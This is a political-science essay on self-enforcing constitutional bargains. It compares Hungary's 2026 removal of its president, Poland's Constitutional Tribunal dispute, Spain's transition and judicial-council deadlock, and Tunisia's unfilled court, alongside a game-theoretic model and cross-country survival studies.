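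In Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), Nóra Chronowski defends the removal as an exceptional measure during a transition. She points out that in 2025 Sulyok signed, without objection, an amendment that allowed the government to suspend some people's citizenship. She also finds precedents in the Fundamental Law, which Fidesz used to end the terms of the supreme court's president and the data protection commissioner. These precedents show that Fidesz's outrage is selective, but they are awkward support for Tisza because European courts ruled against Hungary over both dismissals.

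A Hungarian president can return a bill to parliament once or send it to the Constitutional Court, but must sign it if parliament passes it again, according to The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?*. Sulyok could not have blocked a constitutional amendment, and Tisza's 141 members could have overcome any obstacle he created, which weakens the argument that removing him was necessary. A government with 110 seats would have had much more reason to fear him but could not have removed him.

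Tisza could reply that amending the constitution whenever the court annulled a law would have been worse. Fidesz had done that in 2013, when it wrote several rejected laws into the Fundamental Law. In June, Verfassungsblog (2026) published another argument for acting early, based on the "anticipatory obstruction paradox": a government should wait for evidence that an official is obstructing reform before removing him, but by then reform may be impossible. The danger is real, but the argument would also let any new government remove officials for things they have not yet done. In May, a contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026) had warned that the logic that had served Fidesz would persist unless Tisza respected constitutional principles.

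Who chooses the successors matters at least as much as who is removed. The Helsinki Committee wanted parliament to end the terms of every judge whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful opposition involvement, keep those elected by agreement, and give the present opposition a real role in choosing replacements. This would have removed more judges than the age limit did, but it would have applied the same principle to all of them. The amendment left Tisza able to fill the four vacancies alone, as Fidesz had done before.

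The new twelve-year limit for members of parliament is harder to defend than any of the removals. It will prevent 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing at the next election, according to Gizińska. Few members of a new party have served long enough for it to affect them soon. Fazekas and her colleagues at the Helsinki Committee observe that the limit had no urgent connection with restoring the rule of law. Sereg (2026) reported in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* that the Venice Commission is due to consider the removals on 11 and 12 December 2026.

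### The promised constitution

Magyar has promised to replace the Fundamental Law with a constitution that does not exclude the other side. On 4 December his government published a draft law on how to prepare it and invited comments until 15 January. Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, describes a 40-member drafting body. Tisza would nominate ten members, the parliamentary opposition six, parties outside parliament four, civil society groups seven, legal scholars' institutions ten, and the bar association, the National Judicial Council and the chief prosecutor one each. Magyar expects the work to take about a year.

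No party would control this body, but it would only advise. The government would write the final text, according to *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026), published in a newspaper close to Fidesz. The article also quotes the political scientist Gábor Török, who had criticised Sulyok's removal but thinks the draft law shows real self-restraint. That restraint is voluntary because, unlike South Africa's assembly, Tisza has no agreed principles to follow and no court to enforce them. It could therefore adopt a constitution alone and change the procedure whenever it liked.

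Magyar's promised referendum might give the opposition more influence than its six seats do. The current rules require more than half of all eligible voters to cast valid votes. Tisza won 53 percent of the vote on a turnout of 79 percent, so about 42 percent of the electorate supported it. Even if all of them voted again, a boycott by everyone else would invalidate the result. Máté (2026), in *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre*, suggests that the government may change the rules to avoid this, which would remove its opponents' only chance to block the process.

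Magyar also says that parliament must change the electoral law and that the next election will be held under the new rules. This law will determine how hard it is to meet any two-thirds requirement in the new constitution. If Hungary keeps its present system, another party with 53 percent of the vote could meet the requirement in 2030 and rewrite everything it protects. A more proportional system would make the requirement much harder to meet, but Tisza would lose the seat bonus it has just won.

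### Poland's Constitutional Tribunal

Law and Justice, a conservative party, took control of Poland's constitutional court without coming close to two-thirds of parliament. In October 2015 it won 37.6 percent of the vote and 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm. Although the electoral system is proportional, the party's share of seats was well above its share of the vote because about a sixth of voters had chosen parties that fell below the minimum for winning seats. A constitutional amendment would have needed 307 votes if every member took part. Law and Justice never amended the constitution, so entrenchment worked in the narrow sense that it protected the text.

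But an ordinary majority of the Sejm elects the Tribunal's fifteen judges, who serve nine-year terms. The outgoing majority, led by Civic Platform, was the first to try to exploit this. A few weeks before an election it expected to lose, it elected five judges, two of them to seats that would not become vacant until December. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of the five. The new Sejm declared their elections void and chose five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of them during the night before the Tribunal was due to rule on the dispute.

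The Tribunal ruled that Civic Platform had validly filled three of the seats but not the two that had still been occupied. Duda still refused to swear in the three validly elected judges. Parliament then passed a law requiring the Tribunal to hear cases in order of arrival and to decide them by a two-thirds majority, which would have slowed it drastically. The judges annulled that law in March 2016, and the government refused to publish the judgment. Resistance inside the Tribunal ended in December, when its president's term expired. Duda appointed one of the new judges, Julia Przyłębska, to succeed him, and she admitted the three judges whom Law and Justice had chosen for the disputed seats.

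Civic Platform's early appointments look like a last-minute attempt at insurance. They gave Law and Justice a grievance and an excuse, though they don't explain why it also ignored the valid elections of three other judges. A two-thirds requirement for electing judges, like Hungary's, would have stopped both parties from filling seats on the court alone, since neither had the votes. Hungary's requirement failed because its electoral system gave Fidesz two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Hungary's rule for appointing judges combined with Poland's electoral system would have protected a court better than either country's own arrangements, although seats on the court might have stayed empty for years while the parties argued.

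Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, but the judges it had chosen stayed in office. Donald Tusk's new coalition had 248 seats, short of the 276 needed to override a presidential veto and the 307 needed to amend the constitution, so Tusk, unlike Magyar, could not end an official's term by amendment. In 2024 the coalition passed two laws to reorganise the Tribunal, and President Duda sent them to the Tribunal for review. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, who took office in August 2025, had also run with the support of Law and Justice. In May 2026, the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* argued for removing holdovers from Hungary's defeated government, citing Poland, where such officials had obstructed reform.

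Law and Justice therefore got longer-lasting protection from its appointments than Fidesz did, although it never had the votes to entrench anything. Poland's proportional representation kept Law and Justice from rewriting the constitution and later kept Tusk's coalition from doing so. But the protection is incomplete, because Tusk's government has treated the Tribunal much as Law and Justice did in 2016. It has refused to publish the Tribunal's judgments since 2024, and in December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court.

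## Why winners keep a bargain, and how Spain's held

Spain's governments have mostly kept the country's constitutional bargain, unlike Poland's recent governments. When the Socialists took office in 1982 with a large majority, they kept nearly all of the constitution they had written with the parties they had just beaten. A *self-enforcing bargain* is one that each side prefers to keep, given what the others would do if someone broke it. Whether a bargain is self-enforcing depends on what the winners could gain by breaking it and on who would try to stop them.

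### What cheating is worth

Suppose that two parties compete for office. Governing is worth 10 to a party in each term, and opposition is worth 4, because the constitution protects whoever loses. Each party has an even chance of governing in every later term, so it expects an average of 7. It also values each term at 0.9 of the one before, a figure that economists call the *discount factor*. At that rate, an average of 7 in every later term is worth 63 today, so keeping the rules is worth 73 to the party now in government:

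10 + (0.9 × 7) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 73

The governing party could instead cancel elections and rule without limits. If it succeeded, governing would be worth 12 a term, since no court or rival would constrain it, and 12 in every term is worth 120. If it failed, its leaders would go to prison or into exile and get nothing. The party does better by keeping the rules if its chance of success is below 73/120, or about 61 percent.

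If the constitution did not protect losers, opposition would be worth 0 and the average later term only 5. Keeping the rules would then be worth 55, and the threshold would fall to about 46 percent. A government with an even chance of seizing power successfully would try it. Protection for losers thus helps to enforce itself, because a government that can leave office safely has less reason to cling to power.

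Losers can break the bargain too, by backing a coup or a revolt. If a successful one is worth the same 120 to them, each party will keep the rules up to the following chances of success:

| Party's position | Opposition worth 4 | Opposition worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| In government, 90% chance of governing in later terms | 79% | 76% |
| In government, 50% chance | 61% | 46% |
| In opposition, 50% chance | 56% | 38% |
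| In opposition, 10% chance | 38% | 8% |

Protection makes the most difference to a party that rarely wins elections. Without it, such a party would attempt a coup with less than a one-in-ten chance of success. A party that nearly always wins has little reason to cancel elections even without protection, though it may still want to remove a troublesome court, as in Stephenson's model of alternating parties.

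Protecting the opposition usually reduces the value of governing. If that value fell from 10 to 8, the winner's threshold would be 52 percent, still higher than with no protection. Protection would make the winner more likely to cheat only if governing were worth less than about 6.7. Ginsburg's inequality describes the drafters' choice before an election, but the winner's choice afterwards also depends on whether cheating would work.

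### Who would resist

Whether a seizure works depends on soldiers, officials and citizens, who each have to guess what the others will do. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. Suppose only joint resistance by two groups of citizens can stop a ruler, and each group loses 1 by resisting. The ruler takes 3 from one group and leaves the other alone. The untouched group saves 1 by not resisting. But if the injured group then refuses to help it in return, and the ruler takes 3 from it in every later term, the untouched group loses the equivalent of 27 today. It should therefore resist, as long as it expects the injured group to resist too.

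That expectation is hard to form when people disagree about what counts as an abuse, or when the ruler shares the proceeds with one group. A constitution can help by settling in advance which acts are breaches. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, call such agreed signals *focal points*. According to the summary of Weingast's work in Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions*, clear rules should work better than vague ones because people are more likely to agree that a government has broken them. In 2011, the political scientist James Fearon made a related argument about elections. Everyone notices a cancelled election at the same time, so each citizen can tell when others are likely to protest the breach.

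Lowering the stakes and agreeing on signals both make seizures less attractive, which helps explain why some constitutions last but not whether they deserve to. *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* (2025) argues that constitutions survive by protecting "constituencies with the power to disrupt" them. Those are often the groups that need protection least. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, consider American constitutional democracy self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. The bargain over slavery protected slaveholders, who could leave the union, and gave nothing to the people they enslaved.

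### When power shifts too fast

Fearon also helped to explain why bargains collapse even when both sides would be better off keeping them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he showed that a side that expects to weaken may fight now because its rival cannot credibly promise to be generous later. Robert Powell showed more generally in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargains fail when power shifts too fast for the gains from agreement to compensate the side losing it.

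Suppose a declining side and a rising side share something worth 10 a term, or 100 in all at the same discount factor. A war would destroy 20 of that and give the remaining 80 to the winner. The declining side has a 70 percent chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 56 to it. If its chance will be 40 percent next term, fighting then will be worth only 32, and its rival will have no reason to offer it more than that. The rising side can therefore credibly offer at most the whole 10 this term and 32 next term, worth 38.8 today. This is less than 56, so the declining side fights, even though war reduces the total.

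If the declining side's chance fell by only 5 percentage points a term, the rising side could keep the peace by handing over 9.2 of the first term's 10. It could keep doing this until the chance reached 40 percent, six terms later.

A settlement based on self-interest can survive ordinary elections, because parties that expect to take turns in office allow for changes of power when they accept the rules. John Rawls was too pessimistic about such elections when he thought that the settlement would last only as long as the balance of power behind it. The danger comes from changes that the bargain did not allow for. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* gives the example of a "balance rule" that had kept the numbers of slave and free states equal, which gave the South a veto in the Senate. After 1850 the free states outnumbered the slave states, and their population was growing faster. Abraham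 Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed, but he could not bind later presidents. Eleven of the fifteen slaveholding states seceded after his election.

### Spain agrees on its rules

Franco's officials still controlled the army and police when he died in November 1975, while the opposition could call large numbers of workers out on strike. Encarnación (2003), in *The Legacy of Transitions*, describes 1975 to 1978 as the most intense period of labour protest since the civil war ended in 1939. Each side could hurt the other, a condition that Alberts and colleagues consider necessary for a democratic bargain to last.

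Adolfo Suárez began by using the dictatorship's own procedures. According to Bonime-Blanc's *Constitution Making and Democratization*, he disguised his Law for Political Reform as the eighth of Franco's Fundamental Laws. The law created a parliament chosen mainly by universal suffrage. Franco's parliament, the Cortes, passed it in November 1976 by 425 votes to 59, and 94 percent of voters approved it in a referendum the next month.

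Many members of the Cortes hoped to win seats in the new parliament, and the conservatives among them had wanted majority voting. The law promised proportional representation for the lower house, the Congress, but gave conservatives some protection by guaranteeing every province a minimum number of seats, which favoured rural and conservative areas.

Legalising the Communist Party was the hardest test of whether the reform was genuine. In September 1976 Suárez had assured the generals that he would not do it. He legalised the party on 9 April 1977, arguing that it was better to measure the communists' strength by votes than by unrest in the streets. Their leader, Santiago Carrillo, accepted the monarchy in return, although the Spanish left had long equated democracy with a republic. If the communists had been excluded, a large part of the labour movement would have had no reason to defend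 the new rules.

In the election of June 1977, Suárez's Union of the Democratic Centre (UCD) won 35 percent of the vote and 165 of the 350 seats in the Congress. The Socialists won 29 percent and 118 seats. The Communists won 20 seats, and the right-wing Popular Alliance, led by one of Franco's former ministers, won 16. The provincial minimum and the small size of most districts helped the UCD, but the system left it short of a majority and gave its main rival a serious chance of winning the next election.

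In October the new parliament passed an amnesty by 296 votes to 2. It covered political crimes against the dictatorship and crimes that officials and police had committed while pursuing its opponents. Both sides therefore gained what Dixon and Ginsburg call personal insurance. The amnesty harmed the dictatorship's victims, because Spanish courts have generally refused to hear their cases.

That same month, party leaders signed the Moncloa Pacts, named after the prime minister's residence. Prices were rising by about 25 percent a year. The left accepted limits on wage increases, and the government promised a tax reform and more spending on unemployment benefits, education and housing. The employers' association complained that the UCD was carrying out a socialist programme. Encarnación thinks the agreement worked partly because the parties had strong ties to the people who had to obey it.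 Many union leaders disliked the wage limits but deferred to the Socialist and Communist parties. Without that deference, the two parties would have had much less to offer in the negotiations.

The parties had also begun to write a constitution. The UCD held three of the seven seats on the drafting subcommittee, and the Socialists, the communists, the Popular Alliance and the Catalan nationalists held one each. Together, the UCD and the Popular Alliance had 181 seats in the Congress, enough to pass a text without the left. In early 1978 they seemed about to do so, and the Socialist on the subcommittee, Gregorio Peces-Barba, walked out. Suárez and the Socialist leader, Felipe González, then met to restart the talks, and the UCD went back to seeking agreement with the left.

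The insurance theory offers one explanation for this restraint. The UCD led the Socialists by less than six points and could easily lose the next election. But the UCD also wanted a constitution that the left would not try to replace. The left and its allies had largely written Spain's previous democratic constitution, in 1931, and much of the right never accepted it.

In December 1978, 88 percent of voters approved the new constitution, though fewer than half of the Basque electorate took part. The constitution required proportional representation and created a Constitutional Court of twelve judges with nine-year terms. Each house of parliament chooses four judges by a three-fifths majority. The government chooses two, and the General Council of the Judiciary, which also appoints Spain's most senior ordinary judges, chooses two. Most constitutional amendments also need a three-fifths majority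 in each house.

The drafters were deliberately unclear about the regions. The text affirms the "indissoluble unity" of the Spanish nation and also guarantees self-government to its "nationalities and regions". According to Mueller (2019), this ambiguity was the constitution's genius for decades. It let people with incompatible hopes vote for the same document, but left them with no agreed way to tell when either side had gone too far. The most serious constitutional conflict since then has been over this point. In October 2017 the Catalan government held an independence referendum that the Constitutional Court had suspended, and the Spanish government removed the Catalan government from office. Each side accused the other of breaking the settlement.

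### The coup of 1981 and the election of 1982

The bargain protected army officers' careers, and the amnesty covered their past, but many officers still felt they were losing. They expected regional self-government to break up the country. The Basque separatist group ETA also killed 371 people between 1973 and 1982, by Encarnación's count, many of them soldiers and police officers.

On 23 February 1981, about 200 civil guards under Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero seized the Congress while it was voting on a new prime minister. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Most of the other regional commanders waited to see what their colleagues would do. Shortly after one in the morning, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and announced that he had ordered the commanders to uphold the constitutional order. Milans withdrew his tanks, and Tejero surrendered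 later that day.

This fits Weingast's account of coordination well. A commander who expected the others to join the coup had some reason to join it himself, and from the broadcast all of them learned at once that it would probably fail. But the signal came from the king more than from the constitution. Franco had chosen Juan Carlos as his successor, which gave Juan Carlos an authority over the officers that no elected politician had. The left's acceptance of the monarchy had looked like a concession to the right, but it ended up protecting the left. It is much less certain what would have happened if the king had hesitated. Courts later sentenced Tejero and Milans to thirty years in prison, which made the consequences of a failed coup clear to other officers.

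The Socialists won the election of October 1982 by a landslide:

| Party | Votes, 1977 | Seats, 1977 | Votes, 1982 | Seats, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCD | 35% | 47% | 7% | 3% |
| Socialists | 29% | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Communists | 9% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Popular Alliance | 8% | 5% | 26% | 31% |

The electoral system the UCD had designed now worked against it. The party handed over power and dissolved a few months later. Encarnación cites its collapse in reply to the political scientist Terry Karl, who warned that pacts produce a "frozen democracy" in which the parties that made the deal share power and shut out everyone else. In Spain, the party that had led the negotiations disappeared within about five years. Social spending rose from 9 percent of national income in 1975 to 14 percent in 1986, so the pacts did not prevent redistribution either.

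The UCD's collapse was the kind of rapid shift in power that Fearon and Powell associate with conflict. It passed peacefully, probably because the party's politicians had little to fear from a Socialist government. Many joined other parties, and none needed to flee the country. The military was a greater danger. A few weeks before the election, the authorities had uncovered another plot, timed for the day before the vote.

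### What the Socialists changed in 1985

With 202 seats in the Congress, the Socialists were eight short of the three-fifths needed to amend the constitution or choose the Congress's four constitutional judges. But they had more than three-fifths of the elected senators, 134 of 208. They could also pass *organic laws*, which cover matters such as basic rights and the courts and need only an absolute majority of the Congress, or 176 votes. In 1985 they used such laws to change two protections that the constitution had left open.

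The Constitutional Court's founding law of 1979 had let any fifty deputies delay an organic law by challenging it before it took effect, which suspended it until the judges ruled. When parliament voted in 1983 to legalise abortion in some circumstances, a challenge held up the reform until 1985. The Socialists complained of obstruction. The opposition replied that it had challenged only eight of 31 organic laws. The judges had also upheld some of its objections. After one such ruling, parliament had to remove two provisions from its education law (Perez-Serrano Jauregui 1985).

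Parliament abolished these prior challenges in June 1985. According to the preamble to *Ley Orgánica 4/1985, de 7 de junio* (1985), published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, the challenges had distorted relations between parliament and the Constitutional Court, and the constitution did not provide for them. José María Ruiz Gallardón and 53 other opposition deputies had brought a prior challenge to try to stop the abolition. They argued that a passing majority was breaking the constitutional agreement and taking away the minority's guarantees. The Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional) rejected this argument in *STC 66/1985, de 23 de mayo de 1985* (1985), holding that parliament had created the procedure by ordinary organic law and could remove it in the same way.

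The opposition still had a good deal of protection, because fifty deputies could challenge a law after it took effect, as they still can, and the judges could annul it. If the change reduced the value of opposition from 4 to 3.5 in the worked example, it would lower each party's threshold for breaking the rules by only about two percentage points. The ruling also gave politicians an authoritative answer on whether the government had broken the bargain. The opposition disagreed with it but went on competing in elections.

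In 2015, parliament restored prior challenges, but only for the founding statutes of the self-governing regions. According to the new law (BOE 2015), nearly all of those statutes were already in force when parliament abolished the procedure in 1985. Politicians had since seen the risk of letting the Constitutional Court review a statute only after voters had approved it. In 2010, the court annulled parts of a revised Catalan statute that Catalan voters had approved in a referendum four years earlier, and support for independence grew sharply.

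In 1985 the Socialists also had parliament choose all twenty ordinary members of the General Council of the Judiciary, by a three-fifths vote in each house. The constitution requires parliament to choose eight of them but does not specify who chooses the other twelve, who are judges. At first, judges elected those twelve. According to Groppi's *Setting Standards on Judicial Councils*, this produced a first council dominated by conservative members of the Supreme Court.

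The old method had favoured conservatives because of who happened to be a judge in the years after Franco, which is close to what Hirschl means by hegemonic preservation. The new method gave a veto to any opposition with two-fifths of either house, although it looks like an attack on the courts and the Popular Alliance treated it as one. The Constitutional Court upheld it in 1986 but warned that parties might divide the seats among themselves, which they usually did.

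The Socialists otherwise left the settlement alone. They kept the monarchy, the amnesty, the method of choosing constitutional judges and the main features of the electoral system. They had no reason to replace the electoral system, which had just given them 58 percent of the seats with 48 percent of the vote, and they lacked the votes to amend the constitution alone. Parliament did not amend it until 1992, and then only to let citizens of other European countries stand in local elections. The pattern fits a fairly modest claim about self-enforcement. The winners changed secondary rules that obstructed them and that they could change alone, but did not try to change the rules that allowed them to be voted out.

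### Six years without a new judicial council

The three-fifths rule also let a large opposition party block new appointments, a drawback that became obvious after 2018. The council's five-year term ended that December, but its members stay in office until parliament replaces them. Most of them were conservatives, chosen while the People's Party, the successor of the Popular Alliance, was in power. The party had lost office six months before the term ended. According to Nordot's *Spain's socialists and conservatives end dispute over judicial posts*, it then tried to keep the conservative majority on the council, which it could do by withholding its votes. The party said that judges should first regain the right to elect their representatives.

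A supermajority rule makes rivals compromise only if both suffer when they fail to agree. Here, one side was content with the existing members, so delay suited it. In March 2021 the Socialist-led government tried to make delay less attractive with a law that barred a council whose term had expired from making senior appointments. The deadlock continued, and vacancies on the higher courts went unfilled. Verfassungsblog (2024) describes how the vacancies affected the number of cases the Supreme Court could decide and how long they took.

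The dispute soon reached the Constitutional Court, because the council chooses two of the Court's judges. In December 2022 the government's allies in parliament tried to lower the majority the council needed to choose them. At the opposition's request, the Court voted 6 to 5 to stop the Senate from considering the proposal. Judges had never before halted a bill that parliament was still debating. The opposition had blocked a law before it passed, even though parliament had abolished prior challenges in 1985.

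The two main parties finally agreed on a new council in June 2024, after the European Commission mediated for several months. International IDEA (2024) reports that they gave the new members six months to propose a different method of selection. The members could not agree and submitted two proposals. One would have judges elect the twelve judicial members directly, while the other would let parliament choose them from a list drawn up by judges. In October 2025 the Venice Commission favoured direct election, though it warned that judges' associations could act as proxies for political parties.

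The new council is also divided. In October 2026, its president and eleven members outvoted the other nine on who should sit on its internal committees (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026, *El reparto de Perelló con cuatro mujeres en la Comisión Permanente*). Six Supreme Court posts were still vacant. Filling them takes three-fifths of the council, or 13 votes, one more than that majority had.

The People's Party entered the November 2026 election campaign promising to let judges choose the twelve members and to limit the Constitutional Court's powers, according to Qué!'s *Reforma judicial del PP* (2026). Its record suggests some caution about the first promise. It promised the same before the 2011 election and won an absolute majority, but its 2013 reform left the choice with parliament. Alberto Ruiz-Gallardón, whose father had led the 1984 challenge to save the minority's guarantees, was the justice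 minister responsible. Like Italy's Christian Democrats after the war, the party valued an independent judiciary more in opposition than in government.

Spain could have let a lower majority decide if the required one could not be reached, as South Africa's negotiators did, or made members leave when their terms ended. Either change would have weakened the incentive to wait, though the first would also have encouraged the governing party to hold out until the lower majority applied. Despite this defect, the rule stopped each government from filling the council with its own supporters.

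### Prosperity, Europe and the memory of war

Wealth was one of several other advantages that might explain why Spain's bargain held. The country was much richer in 1977 than in 1931, and people with homes and savings have more to lose from a civil war. Losing an election is also less frightening in a rich country, since a defeated politician can earn a living elsewhere. In the worked example, this would raise the value of opposition independently of the constitution. But the economy was doing badly when the bargain faced its hardest tests, and unemployment had reached about 16 percent by the early 1980s. If prosperity helped, it was through wealth Spain had already accumulated, and it did not prevent an attempted coup.

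The European Community admitted only democracies, and Spain applied to join in 1977. Bonime-Blanc reports that Spanish business leaders badly wanted access to European markets and that European governments pressed for reform. This gave the UCD and the Socialists a strong reason to respect the rules, at least until Spain joined in 1986. It probably mattered less to the officers of 1981, many of whom cared more about national unity than about trade. Membership is a weaker safeguard than the prospect of it. Hungary and Poland were EU members when their governments took control of their constitutional courts. In Spain, Europe's clearest contribution after 1986 was to help end a deadlock that the parties could not end themselves.

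The memory of the civil war probably influenced the negotiators most. Encarnación describes a widespread belief that both sides shared the guilt for the war and that politicians must never let it happen again. Enrique Fuentes Quintana, the economist behind the Moncloa Pacts, told Encarnación that he had drawn on the collapse of the republic of the 1930s, which he blamed on political polarisation during an economic crisis.

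The memory of a civil war makes a failed seizure of power look worse. If failure is worth −50 instead of 0, because it might start a war, the winner in the worked example will keep the rules unless a seizure has more than a 72 percent chance of success. Without protection for losers, the threshold would still be 62 percent, about the same as with protection when failure is worth 0. A country with a recent civil war may therefore stay peaceful for a time even if its rules are poor, and if its rules are good, they may get credit for peace that is partly due to fear.

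The Basque Country suggests a limit to this explanation. Basques had suffered heavily in the civil war and remembered it as well as anyone, but many of them rejected the constitution's terms, and ETA went on killing for three decades after voters approved it. Memory of the war also cannot explain why the Socialists abolished prior challenges but kept the three-fifths rule for constitutional judges, which the number of seats they held explains better. Prosperity, Europe and fear of another war made Spanish politicians want a settlement to last, but they did not determine which parts of it a new majority could change.

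## Features associated with survival across many countries

Spain's prosperity, its hopes of joining the European Community and its memory of civil war make it hard to tell how much the constitution itself helped the settlement. Cross-country studies can compare countries with similar advantages but different rules. But they measure three outcomes: whether a constitution stays in force, whether democracy survives, and whether a party keeps the protection it bargained for.

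One of these outcomes often occurs without the others. Colombia changed regime several times under one constitution, according to *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, while the Dominican Republic had gone through 29 constitutions by 2007, most of them under authoritarian governments. In Poland, Law and Justice took over the court responsible for enforcing the 1997 constitution after 2015, but the text stayed the same. In Spain, Franco's Fundamental Laws lapsed in 1978, but his officials kept the amnesty they had received the year before. A party seeking insurance cares mainly about its own protection, but this is the hardest of the three outcomes to measure, and the largest studies cover the survival of constitutions and democracies instead.

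### Courts, quotas and federalism

*Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2017) tested whether a country's power-sharing rules in one year predicted whether it would still be a democracy five years later. It covered the world's democracies from 1975 to 2015, a period in which 37 broke down. The five-year gap makes it less likely that the rules were a last-minute response to a crisis that was already destroying the democracy.

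Factor analysis, which identifies items that tend to occur together, sorted 19 power-sharing rules into three groups. *Inclusive* rules guarantee particular groups a place in government, for example through reserved seats. *Dispersive* rules give regional governments their own elections and control over matters such as taxes, schools and police. *Constraining* rules limit what any government can do, mainly through courts and guaranteed rights.

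| Kind of rule | All democracies | Democracies within ten years of a civil war |
|---|---|---|
| Constraining | risk of breakdown falls from 4.9% to 2.5% | survival 20.9% more likely |
| Inclusive | no clear effect | survival 8.3% more likely |
| Dispersive | no clear effect | survival 19.7% less likely |

All figures refer to five-year periods. The middle column gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of rule, and the last column compares a country near the bottom of the range with one near the top. The last column is based on only 31 periods of democracy, so the direction of its effects is more reliable than the exact figures.

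The result for constraining rules held in ten groups of fragile democracies, including poor, young and ethnically divided ones. Dispersive rules did worst in countries that had ever had an ethnic war, where moving from few of them to many lowered a democracy's chance of surviving five years from 95.7 to 61.9 percent. Graham and colleagues suggest that regional governments give local leaders the money and armed men to challenge the central government. Reserved offices reassure leaders who still command fighters, but they also tend to shut out new parties. *Online Appendix for "Safeguarding Democracy"* reports that inclusive rules went with more breakdowns in countries with no current or recent civil war.

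The names of the three groups are broader than the rules they cover. Judges' tenure and powers, along with religious freedom, have most of the weight in the constraining index, so the main finding is largely about courts. Compulsory grand coalitions have almost no weight in the inclusive index because they seldom occur together with reserved seats and offices. The benefit of inclusive rules after civil war is therefore little evidence about shared cabinets like South Africa's. Proportional representation and supermajority amendment rules are not among the 19 rules. Graham and colleagues separately tested a measure of legislative checks on the executive and found no effect on survival, which is mild evidence against relying on vetoes.

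Of the 37 breakdowns, 21 were military coups, eight were seizures of power by elected leaders, and eight happened amid civil war or violent protest. Constraining rules were associated with fewer coups and fewer violent breakdowns, which fits the argument that losers who feel safe have less reason to revolt. Their association with fewer seizures by elected leaders was not statistically significant. That is awkward for the insurance theory, in which drafters most fear an elected winner who breaks the rules, but eight cases are too few to rule out an effect. Inclusive rules, by contrast, were associated with fewer such seizures, perhaps because ministers from rival groups learn of a leader's plans early and can organise against them.

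The indexes also record mostly written rules, whether or not officials follow them, so a country could score well for a court that had no judges. Hungary's constraining score would hardly have changed when Fidesz filled the Constitutional Court with judges it chose, because they still had long terms and could annul laws. Graham and colleagues reasonably argue that counting unenforced rules makes strong effects harder to find, so a working court may help more than their estimate suggests.

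### Tunisia's empty court

Tunisia had almost exactly that. Its 2014 constitution, which an elected assembly passed by 200 votes to 12, called for a Constitutional Court of twelve judges within a year of the next parliamentary election. Parliament, the judicial council and the president would each choose four. Parliament had to go first and needed a two-thirds majority, or 145 of 217 votes, for each judge, and by the summer of 2021 it had elected one.

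Each party in Tunisia feared judges friendly to its rivals, and the governing parties had little to lose from delay, since a court without judges could not annul their laws. When Spain's parties failed to agree on a judicial council, the old members stayed in office, but Tunisia's court was new and had no old members. A temporary panel could check bills before the president signed them, but it had no authority over the president's emergency measures.

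In 2021 parliament voted to lower the requirement to three-fifths. President Kais Saied refused to sign the change, arguing that the deadline for creating the Constitutional Court had passed years earlier. On 25 July he dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament under the constitution's emergency article. That article allowed the speaker or thirty members of parliament to ask the court, after thirty days, whether the emergency still existed, but the court had never been created. Saied then ruled by decree, and in July 2022 he replaced the constitution through a referendum in which about 30 percent of voters took part. The following April, police arrested Rached Ghannouchi, the leader of Ennahda, which had been the largest party in the assembly that drafted the old constitution.

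The insurance theory explains fairly well why Tunisia's parties promised to create a court. It explains less well why they never appointed the judges, given that any of them might soon be in opposition. One possible explanation is that the promise placed no immediate limits on the government, while judges would have constrained it from their first day in office. Without judges, the court could not provide the protection the parties had agreed on.

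A working court might not have stopped Saied, who had the support of the army and, at first, much of the public. But a ruling against him would have given his opponents the clear public signal that Weingast thinks resistance needs. It might also have divided the officials who carried out his orders, though Poland's officials kept obeying their government when it defied the Constitutional Tribunal in 2016.

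### Why easily amended constitutions last longer

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* covers 792 constitutions adopted since 1789, which lasted 17 years on average. About half had ended within 18 years, and only 19 percent were expected to last 50 years. Shocks partly explain these short lifespans. A coup more than doubled the risk that a constitution would end in a given year, and defeat in war raised the risk by about half.

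Ginsburg and Melton, two of the paper's three authors, later wrote in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014) that inclusion, specificity and flexibility help a constitution withstand such shocks. Inclusion means involving many citizens and groups in writing and approving the text, so that more people know it and will defend it. The 2007 data support this for democracies, where constitutions lasted longer if voters or an elected convention had approved them. In dictatorships, popular approval made no such difference, presumably because a dictator's referendum is weak evidence of consent.

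Specificity means how detailed a constitution is and how many subjects it covers. The authors had expected long constitutions to go out of date quickly, but found that they lasted slightly longer than short ones. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that detail settles disputes in a crisis and gives the groups named in the text a reason to defend it. They also think that parties able to agree on details probably already trusted each other, in which case the detail may be more a sign of stability than a cause of it. Spain's constitution lasted even though its drafters deliberately left the most divisive question, the status of the regions, vague.

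Flexibility, the ease with which politicians or judges can adapt the text, had the largest effect. A constitution that was easier to amend than most had a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that was harder to amend than most. Giving judges the power of constitutional review cut the yearly risk of replacement by 43 percent. In this theory, courts help a constitution last mainly because they can reinterpret it when circumstances change, whereas in the insurance theory they are valuable because they hold the government to the original terms.

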